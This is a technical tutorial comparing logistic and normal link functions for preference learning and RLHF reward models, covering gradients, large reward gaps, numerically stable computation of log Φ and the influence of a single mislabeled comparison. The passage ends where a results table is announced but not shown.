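# Logistic and normal links in preference learning: gradients, mislabeled comparisons and reward scale at large reward gaps

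## From a reward gap to a preference probability

Preference learning estimates numerical scores from judgments of the form "this one is better than that one". Psychologists developed early methods in the 1920s to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Chess organizations later used a closely related method to rate players, and developers of language models now use such methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses. The developer trains a reward model to give scores that agree with these comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

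All these methods need a rule, called a link, that turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers one option to the other. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve and Thurstone's model uses a normal curve. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recall someone at a conference asking Hamilton why anyone would choose Bradley–Terry over Thurstone. Hamilton answered vaguely, citing analytic niceness and simplicity, and the questioner looked unconvinced. That answer is good enough for close comparisons, where the two curves nearly coincide. The curves differ when one score is far above the other, and the choice of link then affects what a model learns from its data.

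### Comparisons and rewards

A comparison is one recorded judgment that option A is better than option B. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) notes that judges find this easier than ranking a long list. But comparisons only give information about differences between options, so two people can give identical sets of preferences even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

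The reward is the number that the model assigns to each option. In older applications, each option has its own parameter, such as one per chess player or one per brand of soft drink. A language model can produce far too many responses for that. Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that computes a single number from a prompt and a response, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes. All responses share the same parameters, so a comparison between two of them can change the rewards of many others.

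The reward gap Δ is the model's reward for the option labeled better minus its reward for the other option. If A is labeled better than B, then $\Delta = r_A - r_B$. A negative gap means that the model gives a higher reward to the option labeled worse. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

### Noise in the judge's perception

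Judges do not always choose the option with the higher reward, and this inconsistency makes the size of a reward gap measurable. A judge who picks A over B 60% of the time probably sees a smaller difference than one who picks A 95% of the time. If judges always chose the option with the higher reward, a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10 would produce the same data.

In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, turned this into a model. A person who looks at the same handwriting specimen on several occasions perceives a somewhat different degree of excellence each time. So the perceived reward of A is $r_A + e_A$, where $e_A$ is a random error, and the perceived reward of B is $r_B + e_B$. The judge picks whichever looks better at that moment. That means picking A when $r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B$, which rearranges to

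$$e_B - e_A < \Delta.$$

The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that the difference between two errors falls below the gap. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of that difference (the function that gives the chance of a value below any given point), then $P(\text{A chosen}) = F(\Delta)$. The logistic and normal links differ only in the shape of $F$. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) also lists models built on the Cauchy and uniform distributions.

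Thurstone took the errors to be normal, or Gaussian. The difference of two normal errors is also normal, with a variance of

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two errors and $\rho$ is their correlation. A generous mood that lifts both specimens makes the correlation positive, while a contrast effect, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse, makes it negative. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and gives every option the same error. If each error has variance $s^2$, the difference has variance $2s^2$, and

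$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The normal link in its usual form, $\Phi(\Delta)$, follows from choosing the unit of reward so that the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of 1. Thurstone preferred to make the error of a single option the unit, which is why a factor of 1.4142 appears in the Case V formula. A pair on which judges agree 84% of the time is about 1 unit apart under $\Phi(\Delta)$ and about 1.41 units apart on Thurstone's scale. Nothing about the judges differs between the two.

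Case V is a strong assumption when many people supply the labels. Thurstone thought normality was fairly safe for a group of judges as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. A pool of raters in which half like long answers and half dislike them would violate that condition, and neither the logistic nor the normal link corrects for such a split.

### Where the logistic curve comes from

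The same story yields the Bradley–Terry model if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape with a long right tail. Its distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The derivation, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967, takes only a few lines. Write $a = e^{r_A}$ and $b = e^{r_B}$. The perceived reward of A then falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-a e^{-x})$, and likewise for B with $b$ in place of $a$. For the judge to choose A, A's perceived reward must land at some value $x$ while B's falls below it. Summing over all $x$ gives

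$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} a e^{-x} \exp(-a e^{-x}) \exp(-b e^{-x})\, dx = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The last step works because the two exponentials merge into $\exp(-(a+b)e^{-x})$, and what remains is $a/(a+b)$ times a Gumbel density, which integrates to 1. Dividing top and bottom by $a$ gives the logistic link:

$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(\Delta).$$

Thompson and Singh supposed that an impression of an option arises from many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of the stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, but if the strongest stimulus alone determines it, its distribution tends, for many kinds of stimulus, to the Gumbel. This account does little to settle which link suits a given dataset, because nobody observes the errors and, as Hamilton and colleagues show, several other error distributions lead to the same Bradley–Terry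 formula when the rewards are defined suitably. A good fit under the logistic link is therefore weak evidence for Gumbel noise.

The logistic link is easier to interpret because the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A. Each extra unit of gap multiplies those odds by $e$, about 2.72, whatever the starting gap, whereas under the normal link the factor varies with the starting gap.

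### Fitting the rewards

The likelihood loss for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label, which is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ under the logistic link and $-\log\Phi(\Delta)$ under the normal link. (Code for reward models often writes the first as the equivalent $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$.) The loss is 0 if the model gave the label probability 1 and 0.693 if it gave probability 1/2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that minimize the total loss over all comparisons, or equivalently that make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

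Cattelan describes a survey in which 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics compared six foreign universities in fifteen pairs, saying which of each pair would be the better place for a semester abroad. A fit with the normal link gives London a score of 0.982 and Paris a score of 0.561. For a student who chose London over Paris, the gap is 0.421, the predicted probability is $\Phi(0.421) = 0.663$, and the loss is $-\log 0.663 = 0.411$. For a student who chose Paris, the gap is −0.421, the probability is 0.337, and the loss is 1.088.

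With the logistic link, the same gap of 0.421 gives a probability of $\sigma(0.421) = 0.604$ that a student chooses London, and a loss of 0.505. The rewards were fitted with the normal link, and a logistic fit would have spread them out further, so the lower probability does not mean that the logistic model predicts London less strongly.

In the London–Paris comparison, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided evenly, as Cattelan does, gives London 199 of 303. The total loss for a single gap $\Delta$ is $-199\log F(\Delta) - 104\log(1-F(\Delta))$, which is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, 0.657. The logistic link gives this probability at a gap of 0.649 and the normal link at a gap of 0.404, so the logistic gap is 1.6 times the normal one for the same data and the same prediction.

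### Putting the two links on one scale

The mismatch comes from the units. Teaching notes from EPFL give the variance of a standard Gumbel error as $\pi^2/6$. The difference between two independent errors has twice that variance, $\pi^2/3$, so the noise behind $\sigma(\Delta)$ has a standard deviation of 1.814, against 1 for the noise behind $\Phi(\Delta)$. Both figures are conventions rather than findings about judges, because doubling every reward along with the noise leaves every probability unchanged. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that, for logistic models in general, the data identify only the product of the scale parameter and the coefficients, and analysts usually set the scale to 1 by convention. A raw gap of 3 from one reward model is therefore not comparable to a raw gap of 3 from another if the models use different links.

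To compare the logistic and normal links, one multiplies the normal link's reward gap by a conversion factor. Three factors are in common use because there are several reasonable ways to define when the two curves match.

The smallest scaling factor, 1.596, gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The normal curve has a slope of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.399, there and the logistic curve has a slope of 1/4, so the ratio is $\sqrt{8/\pi} = 1.596$. *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021) uses this factor to replace a logistic curve with a normal one. It is the natural choice when nearly all the gaps are small.

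The largest of the three factors, $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.814, gives the two noise distributions the same variance. It fits the middle of the curve poorly because much of the logistic distribution's variance comes from its heavier tails. The mathematician Cook puts the largest difference between the two curves at about 0.022 with this factor and about 0.017 with a factor of 1.6.

The constant 1.702 lies between them and makes the largest difference between the curves as small as possible, just under 0.01. It comes from item response theory, the statistics of educational testing. In *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, Camilli (1994) credits its derivation to work by Haley in 1952.

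No single factor converts a normal gap into the equivalent logistic gap at every probability. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, finds that the logistic gap must be about 1.6 times the normal gap near the center to produce the same probability, 1.70 times at a probability of 0.88 and 1.80 times at 0.96. Extending the calculation gives 1.98 at 0.99 and 2.24 at 0.999. The choice of a fixed factor therefore depends on where on the curve the match should be good.

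All side-by-side figures from here on use 1.702. On this matched scale, gaps are in normal units and the logistic gap is 1.702 times the normal one. Between −1 and 1 the agreement is close:

| Gap in normal units | Logistic gap | Probability, normal link | Probability, logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.702 | 0.159 | 0.154 |
| −0.5 | −0.851 | 0.309 | 0.299 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.851 | 0.691 | 0.701 |
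| 1.0 | 1.702 | 0.841 | 0.846 |

The difference at a gap of 0.5 is less than one percentage point. Someone would need roughly 10,000 independent judgments of the same pair to reduce the standard error of the observed share to half that difference. A fit can also rescale its rewards to absorb part of the difference, which helps explain why the two models usually give very similar results in practice, as Hamilton and colleagues remark.

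### What changes at large gaps

Suppose judges prefer A to B nine times in ten and B to C nine times in ten, but nobody has compared A with C. Under the logistic link, the odds multiply, so the model predicts that judges prefer A to C by 81 to 1. Under the normal link, each observed preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.28, and adding the two gaps gives odds of about 190 to 1, more than twice the logistic prediction. This difference doesn't depend on a conversion factor between the two reward scales, because each model reproduces both observed shares exactly.

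The two links' predictions diverge quickly as the reward gap grows. At a matched gap of 3, the normal link gives the lower-scoring option about a 1 in 740 chance of being preferred, while the logistic link gives it about 1 in 166. A reward model can easily produce gaps this large when it compares an excellent response with a nonsensical one. This leads to three practical problems.

Some labels record the reverse of the intended preference because a rater misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. When the reward gap is large, the fitted model gives such a label a probability near zero, and the penalty for it grows roughly linearly with the gap under the logistic link and quadratically under the normal link. Anyone fitting the model needs to know how far one such comparison can shift the fitted rewards.

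The predicted probabilities may also be too confident. If judges reverse one in fifty of the comparisons that a model rates at 740 to 1, the model may still order every pair correctly, but its probabilities will mislead anyone who relies on them. This is hard to check because reversals are rare where the two links disagree.

The likelihood loss keeps falling as the reward gap in a correctly ordered pair grows, no matter how large the gap already is. Training can therefore keep widening the gaps after the model has the order right. The inflated reward scale then carries over into any later step that uses the rewards' numerical values, such as reinforcement learning.

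## Computing the loss and gradient at a given gap

Fitting software reduces the total loss in small steps. In each step, every comparison pushes toward a wider reward gap between the option labeled better and the other one. The size of that push is the gradient weight, the absolute value of the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap. The curvature, or second derivative, measures how fast the push changes as the gap changes.

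For any link $F$ whose noise has density $f = F'$, the chain rule gives

$$\text{loss} = -\log F(\Delta), \qquad \text{gradient weight} = \frac{f(\Delta)}{F(\Delta)}.$$

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives this form for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and multiplies every gap by a coefficient β. To compute the gradient for each model parameter, the software multiplies the gradient weight by the derivative of the gap with respect to that parameter. The formula for the gap's derivative is the same under either link.

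### Derivatives under each link

The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Its derivative is

$$-\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = -\sigma(-\Delta),$$

so the weight is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. If the model gave the recorded label probability 0.9, the weight is 0.1. If it gave the label probability 0.001, the weight is 0.999. The weight never exceeds 1, however wrong the model is.

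Differentiating again gives a curvature of $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which peaks at 1/4 when the gap is zero and approaches zero in both tails. The gradient levels off in each tail, with its magnitude near zero at large positive gaps and near its maximum at large negative gaps.

Under the normal link, the weight is $w(\Delta) = \varphi(\Delta)/\Phi(\Delta)$, where $\varphi(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the standard normal density. Statisticians call this quantity the inverse Mills ratio. Because $\varphi'(\Delta) = -\Delta\,\varphi(\Delta)$, the quotient rule gives a curvature of

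$$w(\Delta)\,\bigl(w(\Delta) + \Delta\bigr).$$

At a gap of zero, the normal weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798. Kruzhilov compares this with the logistic weight of 0.5. Converting to the matched scale multiplies the logistic weight by 1.702, giving 0.851 per normal unit, slightly more than the normal weight. The same conversion multiplies logistic curvatures by $1.702^2$, or 2.90.

### Growth when the model and the label disagree

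If the label contradicts the model, the gap is $-x$ for some positive $x$, and the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{x}) = x + \log(1+e^{-x})$. The second term is smaller than $e^{-x}$, so the loss grows linearly in $x$.

The normal loss depends on how fast $\Phi(-x)$ shrinks. That probability is the integral of $\varphi(t)$ from $x$ to infinity. Throughout the integral $t/x$ is at least 1, so including it as a factor can only make the result larger:

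$$\Phi(-x) \le \frac{1}{x}\int_x^\infty t\,\varphi(t)\,dt = \frac{\varphi(x)}{x}.$$

A lower bound comes from the function $-\varphi(t)/t$, whose derivative is $(1+1/t^2)\,\varphi(t)$. Integrating that derivative from $x$ to infinity gives

$$\frac{\varphi(x)}{x} = \int_x^\infty \left(1+\frac{1}{t^2}\right)\varphi(t)\,dt \le \left(1+\frac{1}{x^2}\right)\Phi(-x).$$

Together the two bounds confine the gradient weight to a narrow band:

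$$x \;\le\; w(-x) \;\le\; x + \frac{1}{x}.$$

At a gap of −5 the weight must lie between 5 and 5.2, and it is 5.187. Taking minus the logarithm of the same bounds shows that the loss is at least

$$\frac{x^2}{2} + \log x + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi)$$

and exceeds this by at most $\log(1+1/x^2)$. The squared term dominates for large $x$, so the loss grows quadratically. At −5 it supplies 12.5 of a total loss of 15.065.

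Showing that the curvature approaches 1 requires one more term of the expansion. Repeated integration by parts expands $\Phi(-x)$ as $\varphi(x)/x$ times the series $1 - 1/x^2 + 3/x^4 - \dots$, so the weight is approximately $x + 1/x - 2/x^3$. Substituting this into the curvature formula gives about $1 - 1/x^2$. The weight therefore keeps rising by almost one unit for every unit of gap.

### Decay when they agree

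Because $e^{-\Delta}$ is small at large positive gaps, the logistic loss and its weight are both close to $e^{-\Delta}$. Under the normal link, $\Phi(\Delta)$ is close to 1, so the weight is close to $\varphi(\Delta)$, or about $0.399\,e^{-\Delta^2/2}$, and the loss is close to $\varphi(\Delta)/\Delta$.

The next table gives both links on the matched scale, with weights and curvatures per normal unit.

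| Gap | Loss, logistic | Loss, normal | Weight, logistic | Weight, normal | Curvature, logistic | Curvature, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 10.212 | 20.737 | 1.702 | 6.158 | 0.0001 | 0.976 |
| −5 | 8.510 | 15.065 | 1.702 | 5.187 | 0.0006 | 0.967 |
| −4 | 6.809 | 10.360 | 1.700 | 4.226 | 0.0032 | 0.953 |
| −3 | 5.112 | 6.608 | 1.692 | 3.283 | 0.0173 | 0.929 |
| −2 | 3.437 | 3.783 | 1.647 | 2.373 | 0.0902 | 0.886 |
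| −1 | 1.869 | 1.841 | 1.440 | 1.525 | 0.378 | 0.801 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.851 | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.378 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.0327 | 0.0230 | 0.0548 | 0.0552 | 0.0902 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0014 | 0.0103 | 0.0044 | 0.0173 | 0.0133 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00003 | 0.0019 | 0.00013 | 0.0032 | 0.00054 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0000003 | 0.00034 | 0.0000015 | 0.0006 | 0.0000074 |

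In the rows from −1 to 2, the two weights differ by less than 10%. The normal link's weight is almost twice the logistic link's at −3 and 3.6 times as large at −6. Doubling the gap from −3 to −6 doubles the logistic loss. It multiplies the normal loss by 3.1, rather than the 4 that a purely quadratic loss would give, because the logarithmic and constant terms are still significant at these gaps.

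The order reverses at large positive gaps, where the logistic weight is 2.3 times the normal one at a gap of 3, 14 times at 4 and about 230 times at 5. These weights are all small, but a large dataset can contain many correctly ordered pairs, and each one keeps contributing to the gradient for longer under the logistic link.

### Why the normal link pushes harder

The derivatives look simpler with the order of the two options held fixed. Let $d = r_A - r_B$ and $P = F(d)$, and let $y$ be 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. The log-likelihood of the label is $y\log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)$. Its derivative with respect to $d$, which statisticians call the score, is

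$$\frac{y\,F'(d)}{P} - \frac{(1-y)\,F'(d)}{1-P} = (y-P)\cdot\frac{F'(d)}{P(1-P)}.$$

The term $y - P$ is the residual, the label minus the predicted probability. The fraction multiplying it is the slope of the link divided by the variance of the label.

For the logistic link, $F'(d)$ equals $P(1-P)$, so the fraction is exactly 1 at every gap, or 1.702 per normal unit. For the normal link it is 1.60 at a gap of 0, 1.81 at 1, 2.43 at 2, 3.29 at 3 and 5.19 at 5, with the same values at the corresponding negative gaps. When a label contradicts a confident prediction, the residual is close to 1 in size under both links, so this multiplier accounts for nearly all of the difference in weight. When the label agrees with the prediction, the residuals also differ. At a gap of 3 the residual is 0.0060 under the logistic link and 0.00135 under the normal link, and the normal link's larger multiplier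 only partly offsets its smaller residual.

The multiplier grows because the normal tail is steep in proportional terms. Raising a gap from −5 to −4.9 makes the recorded label 67% more probable under the normal link but only 19% more probable under the logistic link. The gain in log-likelihood depends on the proportional gain in probability, so the same small change in rewards raises the log-likelihood much more under the normal link.

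The multiplier is the same for every label on a single pair, so it cancels when the fit sets the gradient to zero. Both links therefore reproduced the observed share of students who chose London over Paris. The links give different answers when comparisons at different gaps share parameters. A Bradley–Terry fit with one parameter per option makes each option's unweighted residuals sum to zero, so its expected number of wins equals its actual number. A normal fit gives more weight to residuals from lopsided pairs, so an option's expected and actual wins generally differ.

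The same multiplier matters when developers grade responses against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that a response passes a criterion as $F(a(z-b))$, where $z$ is the response's quality, $b$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a$ measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. Under the logistic link, ranking responses by inferred quality is equivalent to ranking them by a fixed weighted sum of the criteria they passed. Under the normal link, the most informative weight for a verdict is proportional to $a\,\varphi/[P(1-P)]$, so verdicts count for more when the criterion's difficulty is far from the response's quality, in either direction.

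Yazdani and colleagues compared the two links using $a = 1$ for every criterion and the same difficulties for both links. The logistic link tied every pair of responses that passed the same number of criteria. The normal link separated 83.3% of such pairs on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset. Those distinctions come from the assumed shape of the noise, so how far they can be trusted depends on that assumption.

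### The tail of the noise sets the growth of the loss

The growth rates follow from a more general rule about the noise, which must fall below the gap for a judge to pick the labeled option. Since $f(\Delta)$ is the integral of $f'$ up to $\Delta$, the gradient weight is

$$\frac{f(\Delta)}{F(\Delta)} = \frac{1}{F(\Delta)}\int_{-\infty}^{\Delta} \frac{f'(n)}{f(n)}\,f(n)\,dn.$$

The ratio $f'(n)/f(n)$ is the slope of the logarithm of the noise density, so the weight is the average of that slope over the noise values that could have produced the label.

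For normal noise, the slope of the log density at $n$ is $-n$. If the gap is −3, only noise below −3 could have produced the label. Such noise averages −3.28, so the average slope, which is the weight, is 3.28. The weight grows as the label requires more extreme noise. For logistic noise, the slope is $1 - 2\sigma(n)$, which never exceeds 1, so the average cannot exceed 1 either.

Munteanu, Omlor and Peters (2022), in *p-Generalized Probit Regression and Scalable Maximum Likelihood Estimation via Sketching and Coresets*, study a family of links that covers this range with one setting. Its noise density is proportional to $e^{-|n|^p/p}$. Setting $p$ to 2 gives the normal distribution, setting it to 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails like the logistic, and raising $p$ without limit gives a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. They prove that the loss is convex whenever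 $p$ is at least 1 and that, for a gap of $-r$ with $r \ge 1$,

$$r^{p-1} \;\le\; \text{gradient weight} \;\le\; r^{p-1} + \frac{p-1}{r}.$$

The loss therefore grows like $r^p/p$. At a gap of −3, in each distribution's own units, the weight is exactly 1 for $p = 1$, between 3 and 3.33 for $p = 2$, between 9 and 9.67 for $p = 3$, and between 81 and 82.33 for $p = 5$. (If the tails are heavier than exponential, as with Student-t and Cauchy noise, the weight eventually falls back toward zero.)

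Munteanu and colleagues tried these links on a two-dimensional classification problem in which some points of one class lay far on the wrong side. With $p = 1$ the dividing line fit the majority of points, and the outliers did not shift it. As $p$ rose the line moved toward the outliers, and by $p = 5$ the fit mainly reduced the distance to the most extreme misclassified points. Raising $p$ above 5 changed little.

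Munteanu and colleagues compared $p = 1$ with ordinary logistic regression. The fitted coefficients were very close on two public datasets, but a few differed noticeably on a third, a collection of web spam. In the two-dimensional example, the logistic line lay closer to the lines for $p = 1.5$ and $p = 2$ than to the line for $p = 1$. They attribute this to the many points near the dividing line, where the logistic and Laplace distributions differ most. The tail determines the size of the gradient from an extreme error, but the fitted coefficients also depend on the opposing gradients from comparisons in the middle.

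### Computing log Φ without losing the tail

In 32-bit arithmetic, the term $e^{-\Delta}$ in the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ overflows when the gap is below about −88.7, so code should use the equivalent form $\max(-\Delta, 0) + \log(1+e^{-|\Delta|})$. Standard log-sigmoid functions avoid the overflow.

The normal loss goes wrong at gaps that a reward model can easily reach. Many programs compute Φ from the error function, erf, as

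$$\Phi(\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \operatorname{erf}(\Delta/\sqrt{2})\bigr).$$

At a large negative gap, the error function is $-1 + 2\Phi(\Delta)$, which is just above −1. 32-bit numbers there are spaced $2^{-24}$ apart, or about $6\times10^{-8}$, and $2\Phi(\Delta)$ falls below that spacing at a gap of −5.42. Between −5.42 and about −5.6, depending on how the library rounds, the computed error function becomes exactly −1 and the formula returns zero. The loss is then infinite, and the gradient requires a division by zero. One such comparison can make all of a model's parameters invalid. Even at a gap of −5, rounding alone can change Φ by 5%.

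With 64-bit numbers, the same failure happens near −8.3. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use to train language models, it happens near −3, so the loss should be computed in higher precision even if the rest of the model is not.

Most numerical libraries also offer the complementary error function, erfc, which computes $1 - \operatorname{erf}$ directly, avoiding the subtraction of two nearly equal numbers. The formula $\Phi(\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{erfc}(-\Delta/\sqrt{2})$ stays accurate far beyond −5.4, but eventually the result is too small to store. $\Phi(-14)$ is about $7.8\times10^{-45}$ and the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so Φ becomes zero just past −14. On hardware that rounds the very smallest numbers to zero, this happens at about −13. The logarithm of $\Phi(-14)$, however, is −101.56, which is well within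 the 32-bit range.

The remedy is to compute the logarithm without first computing Φ. PyTorch's *torch.special* (2021), the special-function module of a library for training neural networks, includes a scaled function, $\operatorname{erfcx}(u) = e^{u^2}\operatorname{erfc}(u)$, in which the shrinking exponential has already canceled. For a gap of $-x$ with $x$ positive,

$$\log\Phi(-x) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \log\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{erfcx}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right), \qquad w(-x) = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\operatorname{erfcx}(x/\sqrt{2})}.$$

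PyTorch's documentation gives $\operatorname{erfcx}(10)$ as 0.0561. The argument 10 corresponds to a gap of −14.14, where the formulas give a log-probability of −103.57 and a gradient weight of 14.2 without producing a tiny number at any step.

PyTorch also provides a function for log Φ, called log_ndtr, and its documented value at −3 is −6.6077, which agrees with the table. SciPy has a function of the same name, and its documentation shows that precision can also be lost at large positive gaps. Taking the logarithm of Φ directly in 64-bit arithmetic leaves only five or six correct digits at a gap of 6 and returns exactly zero beyond about 8.3, while log_ndtr stays accurate.

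Earlier documentation for JAX, Google's numerical library, describes one such routine. In 32-bit arithmetic, the routine approximated $\log\Phi(\Delta)$ by $-\Phi(-\Delta)$ for gaps above 5, since $\log(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ for small $q$. It took the logarithm of Φ directly for gaps from −10 to 5 and used the tail series derived above for gaps below −10. The current documentation marks the setting for the number of series terms as ignored, so the implementation has probably changed.

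A function named *log_ndtr* is not necessarily stable deep in the left tail. One small library's documentation describes its version as stable there, but the formula it gives for gaps below −1 is the logarithm of $\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{erfc}(-\Delta/\sqrt{2})$, which would fail near −14 in 32-bit arithmetic if implemented as written.

The gradient needs a separate check because a routine can return a correct loss and an invalid derivative. If automatic differentiation evaluates $\varphi(\Delta)/\Phi(\Delta)$ literally, the numerator and denominator both underflow when $\Delta$ is very negative, giving zero divided by zero. The older JAX routine had its own derivative rule, which lets a library avoid this calculation. The Rust library gam has a function that returns $\log \Phi$ and $\varphi/\Phi$ together, using erfcx to keep the ratio stable even when $\Phi$ underflows. SciPy's function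 returns only values, so anyone who uses it in a hand-written optimizer must supply the gradient.

Checking gaps of −3, −20 and −100 is enough for a quick test of any implementation. The loss should be 6.608, 203.917 and 5005.524, respectively, and the gradient weight should be 3.283, 20.050 and 100.010. Implementations based on erf or erfc fail at −20 in 32-bit arithmetic.

Some code avoids the infinite loss by raising any probability below a floor, such as $10^{-7}$, to that floor. This changes the model, because Φ reaches $10^{-7}$ at a gap of −5.2, and at more negative gaps the loss stays at 16.1 and the gradient is zero. The comparisons that the normal link should weight most heavily then have no effect on the fit. A developer might want to ignore extreme labels, but that should be a deliberate choice of loss, not a side effect of avoiding infinite values.

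## Measuring how far one mislabeled comparison moves the fit

How far one comparison moves the fitted parameters depends on its gradient weight, the features of the two options, and how strongly the other comparisons constrain the parameters. The influence function combines these factors into the rate at which the fitted parameters move as one adds a small amount of a given observation to the data.

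### The influence function for a linear reward

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \theta \cdot x$, where $x$ lists measured properties of an option and $\theta$ holds the weights to be fitted. For each comparison, let $d$ be the features of the option labeled better minus those of the other. The reward gap is then $\Delta = \theta \cdot d$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $d$. At the maximum likelihood fit, the pushes from all comparisons cancel:

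$$\sum_i w(\Delta_i)\, d_i = 0.$$

Now add a comparison with feature difference $d_*$ and gap $\Delta_*$, and count it $s$ times, where $s$ can be a fraction. The term $s\,w(\Delta_*)\,d_*$ joins the sum. The derivative of the gradient weight $w$ is minus the curvature $c$, so differentiating the whole condition with respect to $s$ at $s = 0$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = H^{-1} d_*\, w(\Delta_*), \qquad H = \sum_i c(\Delta_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

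The matrix $H$ is the information matrix, which is large in the directions where the existing comparisons determine $\theta$ well. The influence is therefore $H^{-1}$ times the feature difference times the gradient weight. Setting $s = 1$ gives a first-order estimate of the effect of adding the whole comparison. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for reward models, but with the average loss instead of the total, which multiplies the result by the number of comparisons.

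Consider a mislabeled comparison whose options differ by $D$ units along some direction $u$, and suppose the model's reward rises by $g$ per unit in that direction. The label is reversed, so $d_* = -Du$ and the gap is $-Dg$. The influence is

$$-D\,w(-Dg)\,H^{-1}u.$$

When the feature gap $D$ is already large, the weight under the logistic link approaches 1, so the pull grows like $D$. Under the normal link the weight is close to $Dg$, so the pull grows like $D^2$.

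A bounded gradient weight therefore does not make logistic regression robust, because the weight is only one factor in the influence. *Robust Logistic Regression for Binomial Responses* (Victoria-Feser, 2000) describes the logistic influence function as bounded in the label and unbounded in the features. *Robit Regression* (Liu, 2002) finds that the influence is unbounded under both links and more extreme under the normal. *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation* (Hayashi and Eguchi, 2025) shows that a likelihood fit has this problem whenever the tails of the noise shrink at least exponentially fast. Cauchy noise has much heavier tails, so the weight falls in proportion to $1/D$. This cancels the growing feature gap and keeps the influence bounded.

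Some losses, called redescending, reduce the influence of an extreme label to zero. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that the logistic DPO loss lacks this property.

Leverage is the distance of a comparison's features from the rest. A common measure, which Victoria-Feser also describes, is

$$h_i = d_i^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_j d_j d_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1} d_i.$$

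A comparison's leverage lies between 0 and 1 and averages $p/n$ for $p$ parameters and $n$ comparisons. By a common rule of thumb, leverage above $2p/n$ is high.

### One reversed comparison among a hundred

Take a reward with a single feature, $r = \theta x$, and 100 comparisons in which the two options differ by 1 in $x$. In 84 of them the judge prefers the option with the higher $x$. Either link reproduces this share exactly, with $\theta = 1.66$ under the logistic link and $\theta = 0.99$ under the normal. (Each $\theta$ is in its own link's units here, so only the probabilities are directly comparable.)

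Now add one comparison whose options differ by $D$, with the label reversed. Under the logistic link, each of the 84 comparisons pushes $\theta$ up with weight $\sigma(-\theta)$, each of the 16 pushes it down with weight $\sigma(\theta)$, and the new one pushes it down with weight $\sigma(D\theta)$ times $D$. Setting the total to zero and simplifying gives

$$84 - 100\,\sigma(\theta) = D\,\sigma(D\theta).$$

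For $D = 10$, the right side is almost exactly 10, so $\sigma(\theta)$ must be 0.74 and $\theta$ falls to 1.05. Each unit of feature gap in the reversed comparison lowers the predicted probability on the ordinary comparisons by about one percentage point.

The corresponding equation under the normal link is

$$84\,\frac{\varphi(\theta)}{\Phi(\theta)} - 16\,\frac{\varphi(\theta)}{\Phi(-\theta)} = D\,\frac{\varphi(D\theta)}{\Phi(-D\theta)}.$$

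For $D = 10$ the solution is $\theta = 0.32$, where both sides equal 34.7. The predicted probability for an ordinary comparison is then only 0.63. The table gives the results for other feature gaps.

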